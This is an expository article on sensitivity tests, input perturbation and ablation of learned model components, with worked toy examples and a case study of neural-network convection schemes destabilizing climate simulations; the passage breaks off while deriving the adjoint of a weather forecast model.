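# Sensitivity tests, input perturbation and ablation of learned components in large models

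## What it means to test a learned component, and what it costs

A learned component is a trained part of a larger system. It can be as small as one number in a language model or as large as a whole neural network that represents the clouds in a climate simulation. A training procedure adjusts its numbers until the system's outputs match a set of examples well enough, and nobody specifies step by step what the part should do. The result usually works, but people can't tell why just by looking at the numbers. To find out what the part does, they have to experiment by changing something, running the system again and comparing the outputs.

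Researchers have three basic ways to test a learned component. Input perturbation means changing part of the input and measuring the change in the output. Ablation means removing a component, in practice by overwriting it with a fixed or substitute value. Measuring a sensitivity means finding how much an output changes per unit change in an input or a parameter, either at one point (local sensitivity) or over a range of values (global sensitivity).

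Engineers have run such tests, called sensitivity analysis, on simulations of rivers, reactors and aircraft for decades. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Position Paper* that the methods for interpreting machine-learning models belong to the same field, and that machine-learning researchers have reinvented some of its tools without knowing it. Testing one part of a model takes little computation, but testing every combination of parts is infeasible for anything with more than a few dozen, and large language models have billions of parameters. So researchers use substitutes that need less computation, or skip the test.

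### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation that uses two kinds of numbers. Training fixes the *weights* (also called parameters), and the network reuses them on every input. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. The calculation proceeds in layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's activations by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. A neuron is one such sum together with its nonlinear function.

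The distinction matters for ablation. Overwriting an activation changes one run at one place. Overwriting a weight changes every run until somebody restores it.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design with a few more named parts. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token, hundreds or thousands of numbers long, that runs through the network from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Every layer holds a set of *attention heads* and an *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron), and both take the stream as input and add their output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing s for the stream:

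s after the heads = s + (head 1 output + head 2 output + …)

s after the MLP block = (s after the heads) + MLP(s after the heads)

Heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a set of proportions over that token and the ones before it, then uses them to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the stream. The MLP block is a small network that works on each token separately. The neurons people count in a language model are usually the ones inside these blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

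Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can delete one attention head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum in place. But every later block then receives a different input, and some may compute something different as a result. This can lead to self-repair, in which other components compensate for part of the lost effect after an ablation.

### One small function, several different answers

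The function y = min(1, x1 + x2) adds two numbers and caps the result at 1. If both inputs are 1, y is also 1. The arithmetic is the same whether x1 and x2 are inputs to a whole system or two attention heads that supply the same piece of information.

If y = min(1, x1 + x2) and both inputs are 1, setting either one alone to 0 leaves y at 1. Anyone who tests the inputs one at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. But setting both to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. The *interaction* is the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects does not account for. Here both separate effects are zero, so the interaction is the whole joint effect.

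A gradient does no better. It is the list of local sensitivities of one output to every input or parameter, and a computer obtains the whole list from a single backward pass, which works through the calculation in reverse order. At x1 = x2 = 1 the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either input does not change y. Both slopes are therefore zero, and using them to estimate the effect of removing both inputs also gives zero.

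If both inputs start at 0 instead, y is 0 and both slopes are 1. Switching on either input raises y to 1, so each looks all-important. The gradient predicts that switching on both will give 2, but the result is 1. Neither input is necessary for y to reach 1, and each is sufficient. The function is the same in both experiments, but the starting point determines which of these facts the test shows.

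The result also depends on what the tester puts in place of the missing part. This *replacement value* is usually zero, an average, or the value that the part takes on some other input. Suppose each input is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time, so its average is 1/2. Replacing both inputs with their averages gives y = min(1, 1/2 + 1/2) = 1. By this test, the function works with both inputs removed, which is absurd. The test also relies on a state that never occurs, in which both inputs are 1/2.

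Using a value from another input avoids some of this trouble. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a second input, replaces the same activation with the saved value, and measures the output. The first input might be a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the second the same sentence about the Colosseum. If patching one head's output moves the model's answer from Rome towards Paris, that head carried some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. The patched value is one the model really produces, but the model might never normally produce it together with the second run's other activations. Each patch requires a run, and attribution patching reduces the number of runs by estimating the results from gradients.

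### Removing parts, from brains to programs

Ablation comes from biology. Around 1800, the anatomist Franz Gall held that different parts of the brain house different faculties and that bumps on the skull reveal them. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested this idea by removing parts of animals' brains. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, animals without a cerebrum lost motor function and judgement, and Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread throughout the cerebrum.

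*Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* reproduces a passage in which Gall objects that no one can be certain the effects of the operation stay within the area the surgeon removed. If a function is lost after damage to a part, that does not show that the part alone is responsible for the function. Gall's objection still holds, although he was defending a theory about skulls that was wrong.

Lesion studies still produced some of the best-known findings in neuroscience. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., a patient who could barely form new memories after surgery removed mainly his hippocampus, and they inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* counts this causal link between damage and deficit as the method's main strength. It also calls the method only quasi-experimental, because lesion studies can't rule out other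 explanations, such as small strokes that a patient had before the lesion.

The computer scientist Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" into AI in 1975, in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes ablation as removing a system's components one by one and evaluating the modified system each time. The method suits only components whose removal doesn't disable the system completely.

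Removing components one by one is the weak point of such tests. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried single lesions on a system whose workings are known, the processor of the Apple I and the Atari game console. In a simulation of the chip, they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only some of the games in the remaining 385. The transistors make up adders and other simple circuits that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect may still matter. They form about 1.2 million pairs,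 and single lesions can't show which of those pairs behave like x1 and x2.

Double lesions can also have effects that the toy function doesn't allow for. When an animal has lost part of its sight through damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain, a second lesion, to the superior colliculus, can restore some of it. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, conclude from cases like this that, strictly, only a test of every combination of intact and injured regions gives the true contribution of each. They looked at eight regions per hemisphere, which gives 2^8 = 256 combinations. Their 148 stroke patients had only 77 lesion patterns on the left side and 72 on the right, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the scores for all 256 combinations.

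From the completed table they computed each region's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. It is the average change that occurs when the region is added, taken over every possible order of adding the regions one at a time. In the two-input example, whichever input is added first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input therefore gets 1/2, which is much more sensible than the zeros from single removals, although we can no longer tell from the number alone that the two inputs can replace each other.

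A neural network is in most respects easier to experiment on than a brain. A researcher can remove exactly one attention head, put it back, and repeat the test on ten thousand inputs. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* lists recovery over time, redundancy between circuits and dependence on context as conditions under which a lesion fails to show that a region is necessary. A network with fixed weights can't recover over time, but redundancy and context dependence are both common in large networks.

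### Three levels of understanding

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, propose a scale for neural networks in climate science that can describe how much someone understands after a test like this. *Instrumental* understanding is knowing how well a model performed, for instance its error rate. *Statistical* understanding is being able to give a reason for trusting the model based on how its outputs depend on its inputs. *Component-level* understanding is being able to identify a specific part of the model as the cause of erratic behaviour, or as the crucial reason the model works.

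For the toy function, someone who has checked that y is correct for every combination of 0s and 1s has instrumental understanding. Someone who knows that y depends equally on both inputs has statistical understanding. Someone needs component-level understanding to say that the cap at 1 is why losing one input does no harm.

O'Loughlin and colleagues classify three methods as statistical because a person can apply them without knowing the model's components: input perturbation, Shapley values for input features, and gradients of the output with respect to the input. At the component level, they draw on conventional climate models, where scientists can often trace an error to one sub-model, such as the one for clouds. They also give a few examples from machine learning, including one in which researchers identified which neurons of an image generator control the trees or the doors in its pictures.

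The scale is useful, but its highest level is too easy to reach. A person can point to the Donkey Kong transistor, and removing it stops Donkey Kong, so this meets the definition of component-level understanding. But the ablation shows only where the part is and what happens without it, and someone still has to work out what the part computes. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that such understanding comes in degrees. They also warn that even a conventional climate model is only loosely modular, because its behaviour arises from interactions between the modules and can't be found by adding up their separate results.

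### Sensitivity at a point and over a range

The oldest kind of sensitivity analysis is local. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes it as choosing a typical value for every input and computing the derivatives of the output at those values. The most common design in engineering is the one-at-a-time test, which varies each input while holding the others fixed. Global methods date from the late 1980s and consider the whole range over which the inputs can vary.

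*Morris screening* is the cheapest step from local to global. It repeats the one-at-a-time test from several random starting points on a grid. At each of them the analyst moves input j by a fixed step Δ and computes an elementary effect:

E_j = [ f(x with x_j raised by Δ) − f(x) ] / Δ

After r repetitions (4 to 10 are usually recommended), each input has r such effects. The average of their absolute values, M_j, measures how much the input matters. If their standard deviation, σ_j, is small next to M_j, the input has much the same effect everywhere, as in a linear model. If the two are of similar size, either the response is curved or the input interacts with others, and the method doesn't distinguish between these cases.

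Iooss and Lemaître apply Morris screening to a river flood formula with eight inputs. Five repetitions took 45 runs and showed that three of the inputs (the length and width of the river stretch and its upstream level) had no influence on the flood height or the cost of the dyke. In the two-input example, the effect of x1 is 1 when x2 is 0, and 0 when x2 is 1. If the two cases are equally likely, M and σ are both 1/2. So Morris screening detects both that x1 matters and that its effect varies, which the test at x1 = x2 = 1 missed.

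*Sobol indices* go further and divide up the variance of the output. The analyst lets all the inputs vary at random, independently of one another, and asks how much of the variation in y goes with each of them. The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var( E[y | x_i] ) / Var(y)

Here E[y | x_i] is the average of y over all the other inputs when x_i has a known value. The interaction index of a pair is the share of variance that goes with the two inputs jointly, minus their two first-order shares:

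S_ij = Var( E[y | x_i, x_j] ) / Var(y) − S_i − S_j

The total index T_i adds up every term that involves input i, alone or in combination, and it equals

T_i = 1 − Var( E[y | all inputs except x_i] ) / Var(y)

If each input of the toy function is 0 or 1 with equal chance, y is 0 only when both are 0, one time in four, so its mean is 3/4 and its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The average of y is 1 when x1 is 1 and 1/2 when x1 is 0. The variance of these two equally likely averages is 1/16, so S_1 = (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3. By symmetry, S_2 is also 1/3. The remaining third is the interaction, so each total index is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The totals sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

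These results depend on how the inputs vary. If each input equals 1 in 99% of cases, which is closer to how two reliable components back each other up, the same calculation gives first-order indices of about 1% each and an interaction of 98%. Any method that computes only first-order indices will therefore miss almost all of this kind of redundancy.

Sobol indices and ablation can also disagree in the opposite direction. In *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, Ochnio and de Angelis (2025) trained a network with five neurons to approximate a cubic curve. They computed total Sobol indices for its 16 weights and biases, letting each vary by up to 1 on either side of its trained value. One bias had a trained value of exactly 0, so setting it to zero would change nothing. Yet its total index reached 0.87 when the network's input was 0, the highest figure for any of the 16 parameters.

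### Counting the runs

The standard way to estimate Sobol indices is called pick-freeze. The analyst draws two independent tables of N random input settings each. For every input, the analyst makes another table by copying the first and replacing that input's column with the one from the second. Comparing this mixed table with the first, which differs only in that input, gives the input's total index. Comparing it with the second, which matches only in that input, gives the first-order index. With d inputs, there are d + 2 tables of N rows. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) accordingly gives the number of runs as N(d + 2).

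| Test | Runs for d inputs | Runs for 100 inputs | Result on the two-input example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from one point | d + 1 | 101 | 0 for both inputs at x1 = x2 = 1 |
| Morris screening | r(d + 1) | 1,010 (r = 10) | M = 1/2, σ = 1/2 |
| First-order and total Sobol indices | N(d + 2) | 102,000 (N = 1,000) | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Every subset of parts removed | 2^d | about 1.3 × 10^30 | the full table of y |
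| Gradient | one run and one backward pass | the same | 0 for both inputs at x1 = x2 = 1 |

If one run of a simulation takes an hour, 102,000 runs take more than eleven years on one machine. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a figure of 14,000 runs or more for a variance-based analysis of a model with 12 inputs, which matches the formula N(d + 2) with N = 1,000. That is about a hundred times as many runs as a Morris screening needs. A thousand samples may still be too few. Iooss and Lemaître write that, in common practice, it can take 10,000 runs to estimate the index of a single input to within 10%.

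Testing interactions becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) gives the total number of terms for k inputs as 2^k − 1, so a model with 10 inputs has 1,023 terms, 45 of which are pairs. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives the pick-freeze sample size for the full set of indices as 2^p × n, for p inputs and a base sample of size n. Even a language model that isn't especially large can have 350,208 neurons, which form about 61 billion pairs. At a thousand runs per second, ablating every pair would take nearly two years for a single prompt, and ablating every triple would be infeasible.

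First-order indices can be estimated without a separate set of runs for each input. Portone and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, work with models that have more than 10,000 inputs, and they estimate these indices from any existing set of N samples. They sort the samples into bins by the value of one input, measure how much the output still varies inside the bins, and attribute the reduction in variance to that input. Then they sort the same samples by the next input, so the number of runs stays at N however many inputs there are. However, the estimates are noisy. With a thousand inputs and a thousand samples, many tiny indices come out too large, and the estimates can sum to far more than the theoretical limit of 1, so the method needs a filter for indices that are indistinguishable from zero. Total indices need far more samples, and Portone and colleagues leave them out.

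The gradient takes less compute than anything else on the list. A backward pass takes a small multiple of the compute of an ordinary run, however many parameters the model has. Climate and ocean modellers have long used the same technique, which they call the adjoint method, for models with very many inputs.

### What a proxy gives up

A proxy is a measurement that takes less compute than the test one would want to run and is used in its place. The gradient can serve as a proxy for ablation, but it describes an infinitesimal change, and ablation is a large one. The estimate is therefore accurate only to the extent that the function is roughly linear between the two states. This condition fails at x1 = x2 = 1, because the function stops being flat as soon as the sum drops below 1.

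One-at-a-time tests do make the full-sized change, but they miss interactions between inputs. First-order Sobol indices miss them too, but in the toy example the indices sum to only 2/3, which at least suggests that inputs interact. In a model with thousands of inputs, such a shortfall doesn't show which inputs are involved, and the noise that Portone and colleagues describe could easily hide it.

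The third loss, realism of the tested state, is harder to measure, and it also affects the methods that need the most computation. Standard Sobol sampling draws every input independently, so a test of a weather model might include air at −30 °C with the moisture of the tropics. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that machine-learning models usually train on inputs that depend on one another, which leaves large regions with little or no training data, where the model's outputs reflect no real process. Those outputs are still accurate facts about the model and seem useful for finding failures, but they are a poor guide to what a part does in normal use. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing effects only where the training data are dense, which is possible for some methods, including elementary effects and derivatives.

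The usual compromise in sensitivity analysis is to screen all the inputs with a method that takes little compute, then test only those that pass with a method that takes more. If the screen discards an input that matters, the later tests will miss it too. With five Morris repetitions, the chance of seeing no effect from x1 in the toy function is 1 in 32. A screen that uses the gradient at x1 = x2 = 1 discards both inputs every time.

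## A neural network for clouds and convection inside a climate model

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically 25 to 200 km wide, and computes how air, heat and moisture move between them. A thunderstorm is too small for the model to simulate, but the model still has to include its effects, because storms carry heat and water from the surface to the upper atmosphere. Modellers add a *parameterization*, a formula that estimates the combined effect of the small-scale processes in a cell from the cell's average state. Experts usually write these formulas by hand, and the formulas are one of the largest sources of uncertainty in climate projections.

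A model with cells of about 4 km can simulate storm systems directly, but running it over the whole globe for centuries takes too much computation. *Super-parameterization*, which places a small cloud simulation inside every coarse cell, takes less computation but is still too slow for long projections. But either method can produce a few months or years of data, with millions of examples of what storms did under given conditions. A neural network can learn from these examples and then replace the formula. Modellers call the combination a *hybrid model*.

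The network usually works on one column of air at a time, the stack of cells above one patch of the surface. Its inputs are the temperature and humidity at every height and a few other values, such as the sea-surface temperature. Its outputs are the heating Q1 and the moistening Q2 at every height, which the climate model adds to its own equations:

rate of change of the air's energy = effect of the large-scale flow + Q1

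rate of change of its humidity = effect of the large-scale flow + Q2

### Why an accurate network can crash the model

An *offline* test gives the network stored inputs and compares its outputs with stored answers. An *online* test runs the network inside the climate model, where every output changes the next input. Errors can accumulate online but not offline, where each prediction starts from a correct state.

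In *climt-paraformer*, Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to imitate a conventional convection formula in a single-column model. A plain network and one with a memory of earlier states had similar errors offline, but online the network with memory crashed after 1,388 ten-minute steps (just under ten days) and the plain one after 2,620 (18 days). Transformers, which had lower offline errors, ran for ten simulated years.

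Offline scores can also rank networks in the wrong order. At Météo-France, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, paired a convection network with a second network that determines whether a column has deep convection. The offline error was lowest without the second network, when the convection network acted everywhere. In five-year online runs, however, that version produced far too much high cloud, and adding the second network eliminated most of the excess.

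There are two main explanations for the crashes. The first is that nothing limits the heating a neural network can predict once its inputs leave the range of the training data. A random forest, another machine-learning method, averages over real training examples, so its outputs stay bounded, and it seems to cause fewer crashes. The second is that a network can predict well from a correlation that isn't causal. If moist air high up always accompanies heavy rain, it predicts rain well, whichever causes the other. Using that correlation makes the network more accurate offline, but online the network's own output changes the moisture, so the direction of causation matters a great deal.

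### Three networks from two projects

Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) wanted to predict such crashes before connecting a network to a climate model. In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, they examined networks from two earlier projects.

*Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining* (Brenowitz and Bretherton, 2019) trained a network on data from a near-global simulation of an ocean-covered planet, with a 4 km grid and 34 heights. The data covered 80 days, saved every three hours and averaged onto cells 160 km wide. Q1 and Q2 don't appear separately in such data, so Brenowitz and Bretherton calculated how much the large-scale flow alone would have changed each cell and counted the rest of the change as Q1 and Q2. The network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons. With temperature and humidity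 from all 34 heights as inputs, it crashed the coupled simulation after six days.

The other two networks, NN-stable and NN-unstable, were each trained on about 140 million examples from super-parameterized simulations and had nine layers of 256 neurons. A climate model ran for several years with NN-stable, but with NN-unstable it crashed within 2 to 15 days in every run. The training simulation for NN-unstable had 32 cloud columns per cell, compared with 8 for NN-stable, and its developers tuned NN-unstable less. Comparing the two can show whether a test distinguishes a stable network from an unstable one, but it's a poor way to find out what made one of them unstable, because they differ in both training data and tuning.

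### Changing the inputs

In the tropics, rain increases steeply with moisture in the lower and middle atmosphere, and a stable lower atmosphere, with air that is warm relative to the sea below it, keeps clouds shallow. Brenowitz and colleagues measured moisture as the total water between the 850 and 550 hPa pressure levels, and stability as the potential temperature at 700 hPa, about 3 km up, minus the sea-surface temperature. They sorted the training columns into bins by both measures, averaged the columns in each bin, and gave the network each average column as input.

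This kind of input perturbation avoids most of the unrealistic states that one-at-a-time tests create, because the whole column changes from bin to bin roughly as real columns do. But moisture and stability tend to change together, so the test can't fully separate their effects.

Predicted rain minus evaporation rose steeply with moisture, as in the training data, and stability mattered mainly at intermediate moisture. In the network trained on the near-global simulation, lower stability also changed the heating from a shallow to a deep profile, as the physics predicts. This network had crashed its model after six days, even though its results here looked plausible. The binning did expose a fault in NN-unstable, which heated and moistened moist, unstable air too much.

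### The linear response function

The *linear response function* is a matrix of local sensitivities. It contains the change in heating and moistening at every height per unit change in temperature or humidity at every height:

M_ij = change in output i / small change in input j

With two variables at 34 heights, the Jacobian is a 68 × 68 matrix with 4,624 entries. Automatic differentiation, the technique used in the backward pass, computes them.

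Brenowitz and Bretherton compared their network's matrix with matrices that the atmospheric scientist Zhiming Kuang obtained by perturbing a simulation that resolves clouds. In Kuang's matrices, the heating at a given height depends mostly on the air below, because storms start low and grow upwards. In the network's matrix, heating and moistening at every height depended strongly on the humidity near 200 hPa, about 12 km up. Adding one gram of water per kilogram of air there dried the air at all lower heights by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day, which Brenowitz and Bretherton call "a physically nonsensical result".

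The network predicts more rain and heating when there is extra moisture near 200 hPa because of a correlation in its training data. Storms lift water to that height, where it lasts only about three hours, and the data were three hours apart. Moisture there was therefore a reliable sign that a storm was under way, and the network treated it as a cause of the storm. In a coupled run this produces a feedback loop. The heated air rises and carries up more moisture, which makes the network predict still more rain and heating. Eventually the model develops an enormous storm in a single grid cell and crashes.

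### Removing the upper-atmosphere inputs

Brenowitz and Bretherton then trained a network without humidity inputs above about 450 hPa or temperature inputs above about 225 hPa. They also set its outputs at those heights to zero, apart from a later correction for average errors. This was ablation with retraining, so the new network could adapt to the missing inputs.

The coupled model now ran for up to 100 days without crashing. The network's responses to its remaining inputs were about ten times smaller than before and looked more like Kuang's. Over ten-day forecasts, errors in temperature and humidity were half those of the same coarse model without the network. That baseline was weak, because it had no convection formula and crashed after nine days.

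Brenowitz and Bretherton had removed humidity and temperature together, so they couldn't tell which one had caused the instability. Running the full model with each combination of inputs would have shown which, but Brenowitz and colleagues used a proxy instead.

### A simple wave model as a proxy for the full run

The matrix M describes one isolated column, but the crashes involve winds that connect columns. The proxy therefore couples M to the simplest flow that can carry the feedback, small waves in a two-dimensional slice of atmosphere with no rotation and no average wind. Let q, s and w be small departures from the average humidity, energy and vertical velocity, and let q̄ and s̄ be the averages at height z. Then

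∂q/∂t = −w · dq̄/dz + Q2′

∂s/∂t = −w · ds̄/dz + Q1′

∂w/∂t = acceleration from buoyancy − w / (5 days)

The matrix M supplies Q1′ and Q2′, the network's responses to q and s. Rising air changes the humidity and temperature, the network turns those changes into heating, and the heating changes the buoyancy, which changes the rising motion.

For waves of a given length, all this reduces to multiplying the list (q, s, w) by one larger matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of that matrix describes a possible wave, which evolves in time as e^(λt). The real part of λ is the growth rate, and the imaginary part divided by the wavenumber k gives the speed, apart from the sign. A computer can do this calculation for many wavelengths far faster than it can run a climate model.

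Brenowitz and colleagues removed upper-atmosphere inputs by setting their entries in M to zero, which is equivalent to holding those inputs at their average values. The speeds below are for the fastest wave that grows by more than about 5% a day.

| Upper-atmosphere inputs kept | Fastest growing wave | Full coupled run |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | not run |
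| Temperature only | 100 m/s | not run |
| Neither | 1 m/s | stable |

The fast-growing waves disappear only when both inputs are removed, so removing one at a time misses the effect, as with y = min(1, x1 + x2). However, the evidence for the two middle rows comes only from the proxy, and a network retrained with only humidity removed might behave differently from one with zeros in its matrix.

Some waves still grew after both removals, but they stood still or moved very slowly. One grew about 2.7-fold in about three days and resembled the way storms cluster in detailed simulations, so it may be realistic. With all inputs in place, one wave travelled at 44 m/s and grew 3.6-fold per day, with a vertical structure unlike any known storm system. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that growing waves are dangerous when they move faster than 5 m/s. That threshold is a rule of thumb from a handful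 of networks, so it would be unwise to rely on it for a new network.

### When removing inputs did not help

The same repair failed on NN-unstable. Brenowitz and colleagues blanked its temperature and humidity inputs above 274 hPa, but the climate model still crashed after about three days, so something else caused the crashes with this network.

The network's linear response function was hard to use because the raw derivatives were so noisy that even NN-stable appeared to support waves faster than 300 m/s. The network's output evidently changed sharply with tiny changes in its input, and a derivative at a single point reflects those sharp changes. The researchers therefore added random noise to the inputs many times, computed the matrix for each noisy copy, and averaged the matrices. They call this *input regularization*.

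With 1% noise, NN-stable had only a few slowly growing waves, while NN-unstable had many that grew at about 1 per day, or 2.7-fold daily, and moved at 5 to 20 m/s. More noise smoothed the response further, and at 25% the growth rate of NN-unstable's fast waves had fallen to about 0.001 per day.

This gave the researchers a prediction to test in the full climate model. In the proxy, growth rates fell most sharply at about 16% noise. For the test, the researchers replaced each output of NN-unstable with the average of its outputs on 128 noisy copies of the input, and started runs from four initial states at each of five noise levels. No run lasted longer than 21 days with 15% noise or less, but the runs lasted much longer with 20% noise. This agreement is impressive because the proxy omits rotation, which matters in the middle latitudes, where the crashes occurred.

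The test was not quite a prediction made in advance, though, because the researchers chose its atmospheric state by tracing an actual crash back to where it began. This can't be done for an untested network. They also don't recommend noise as a general cure, because it pushes the inputs outside the training data.

### Why this case is tractable

The 2019 network had only 70 inputs: 68 temperatures and humidities, the sea-surface temperature and the incoming sunlight. Changing each input separately takes 71 runs, including one with no changes, and changing every pair takes another 2,415. Because the network is small, all these runs take very little computation.

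More importantly, physics provides an expected answer. The 200 hPa sensitivity looked wrong because storms grow from below, and Kuang's matrices supplied a reference that didn't depend on the network. Without that knowledge, researchers would have had no reason to treat a strong response to upper-level humidity as an error. The coupled run then provides a clear check, since the simulation either crashes or keeps going.

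### Later networks run for years, but unpredictably

Newer hybrid models are far more stable. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed up a Kaggle competition in which about 700 teams competed for $50,000 to predict the output of a super-parameterized model offline. They tested five network designs inspired by the winning teams and an existing design, the U-Net. They trained each of the six designs in five configurations with three random seeds, then ran all 90 networks online, most for up to five simulated years.

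| Configuration | Notable online failures and successes |
|---|---|
| Standard | The ConvNeXt design drifted badly; all the others were stable |
| Network also predicts its own error | One Pao Model run crashed in year 4; one Encoder-Decoder LSTM run had persistently high temperature errors |
| Extra penalty on errors in vertical differences | One Pure ResLSTM run crashed in year 5 |
| Each input given in three scalings | Every U-Net, ConvNeXt and Pao Model run drifted badly or crashed |
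| Extra inputs, including earlier states | The Squeezeformer design crashed within ten days; ConvNeXt had the lowest temperature error |

Offline scores barely changed with the random seed, but the seed could determine whether a simulation crashed in its fourth year. The extra inputs raised the offline scores of all six designs. Online, they turned ConvNeXt from one of the worst designs into one of the best and made the previously stable Squeezeformer unusable. The results of an input test on one network may therefore not apply to another network trained on the same data. The differences between designs are also uncertain because each combination was tested with only three seeds.

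The extra inputs also improved the simulation of extreme rain, and Lin and colleagues write that finding out why would take a more detailed ablation study. These inputs raise the number of values per column from about 560 to about 1,400. Perturbing them one at a time offline would still be easy, but testing each one online would require a new simulation of several years.

### Blanking the inputs of a sea-ice solver

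Removing inputs can also make a stable system fail. Margenberg and Mehlmann (2025), in *A Hybrid Neural Network-Finite Element Method for the Viscous-Plastic Sea-Ice Model*, simulated drifting sea ice on an 8 km grid and used a network to add finer detail after each time step. With the network, a run took about 250 seconds and showed roughly as many cracks and ridges as a 4 km simulation that took about 2,750 seconds.

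The network receives the ice velocity, the residual (the amount by which the current solution fails to satisfy the equations) and the shape of the grid cells. Margenberg and Mehlmann set either the velocity or the residual to zero without changing the weights. The solver uses Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess until the equations balance. In both tests, the guesses got worse at a later time step and the solver failed.

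They explain that the network's correction acts as an extra force in the next time step. The network needs the velocity to adapt the correction to the local state of the ice, and the residual to set the correction's size and shrink it to zero when the solution is already good. They conclude that stability requires both inputs.

A velocity of zero means motionless ice, and a residual of zero means a perfect solution. The network had probably seen few examples of either alongside ordinary values of the other input, especially as the researchers left out the first 30 time steps, when the ice starts from rest. The experiment therefore shows only that the trained network needs both inputs. A network trained without one of them might have learned to work without it, as the climate network did without its upper-atmosphere inputs.

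### Slow drift

The wave test uses a linear approximation around one state and looks for fast growth, so it cannot establish that a climate simulation will stay realistic for decades. Suppose two networks have identical sensitivities, but one heats the air by 0.1 °C per day too much. This constant error disappears when you take derivatives, so both networks have the same matrix and the same growth rates. After 100 days, the simulation using the biased network could be 10 °C too warm if nothing else in the model compensated.

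Something like this happened with Brenowitz and Bretherton's repaired network. It no longer crashed, but within two weeks tropical rainfall had dropped to 40% below its level in the reference simulation, and the main tropical circulation had weakened by about half. *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019) also lists this drift as a problem the repair left unsolved.

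Drift can also make a simulation crash. The plain network that Wang, Yadav and colleagues tested followed the reference closely for most of its 18 days and then failed abruptly. They attribute the failure to small biases that accumulated until the model crossed a threshold. In *CondensNet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one hybrid simulation failed on day 107, after water vapour built up at 200 hPa and above. Adding a network that corrects excess water vapour stabilized this kind of model in all six unstable cases the researchers tried.

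Eigenvalues can give false reassurance even over short periods. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) points out that they limit a disturbance's long-run growth but not its initial growth. With the kind of matrix that neural networks typically have, a disturbance can grow considerably, and may leave the range of the training data, before it decays.

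Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the first movement towards the edge of the training data is linear and that the final blow-up isn't, so they claim only that their wave test covers the first stage. The test can still help with a late failure if the researcher starts from a state close to the failure. For example, in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026), runs of the hybrid model NeuralGCM broke down after 113 to 129 days, and growth calculations helped to trace the problem to its learned network. For untested networks, it makes sense to use the wave test to reject bad candidates before using computing time on coupled runs. The remaining candidates still need runs of several years, with more than one random seed.

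## Forecast gradients checked against physics

The convection network had only 70 inputs, so changing each one in turn was easy. Networks that forecast global weather take in far more. The Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), for example, predicts 73 variables six hours ahead from their current values on a quarter-degree grid, about 76 million numbers in all. Perturbing each number separately would take more than two years at one forecast per second. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, used a single backward pass to compute the sensitivity of one forecast quantity to every input within minutes on an ordinary processor.

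These sensitivities describe the network and may or may not resemble those of the atmosphere. The best way to check is to compare them with the sensitivities of a physical model.

### The adjoint of a physical model

Weather forecasters needed such gradients long before they had neural networks. Before each forecast, they have to find a starting state of the atmosphere that fits the latest observations. A method called 4D-Var does this by repeatedly adjusting the starting state to reduce the mismatch, which requires calculating how the mismatch depends on every number in that state.

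Let F be a forecast model that turns a starting state x₀ into a later state x_t. For a small change δx₀ in the starting state,

δx_t ≈ M δx₀

where M is the matrix of local sensitivities of every output to every input. Meteorologists call this the *tangent linear model*. Now choose a single forecast quantity J, such as the average wind speed over one bay, and write g_t for the gradient of J with respect to the later state. Then

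change in J ≈ g_t · (M δx₀) = (Mᵀ g_t) · δx₀

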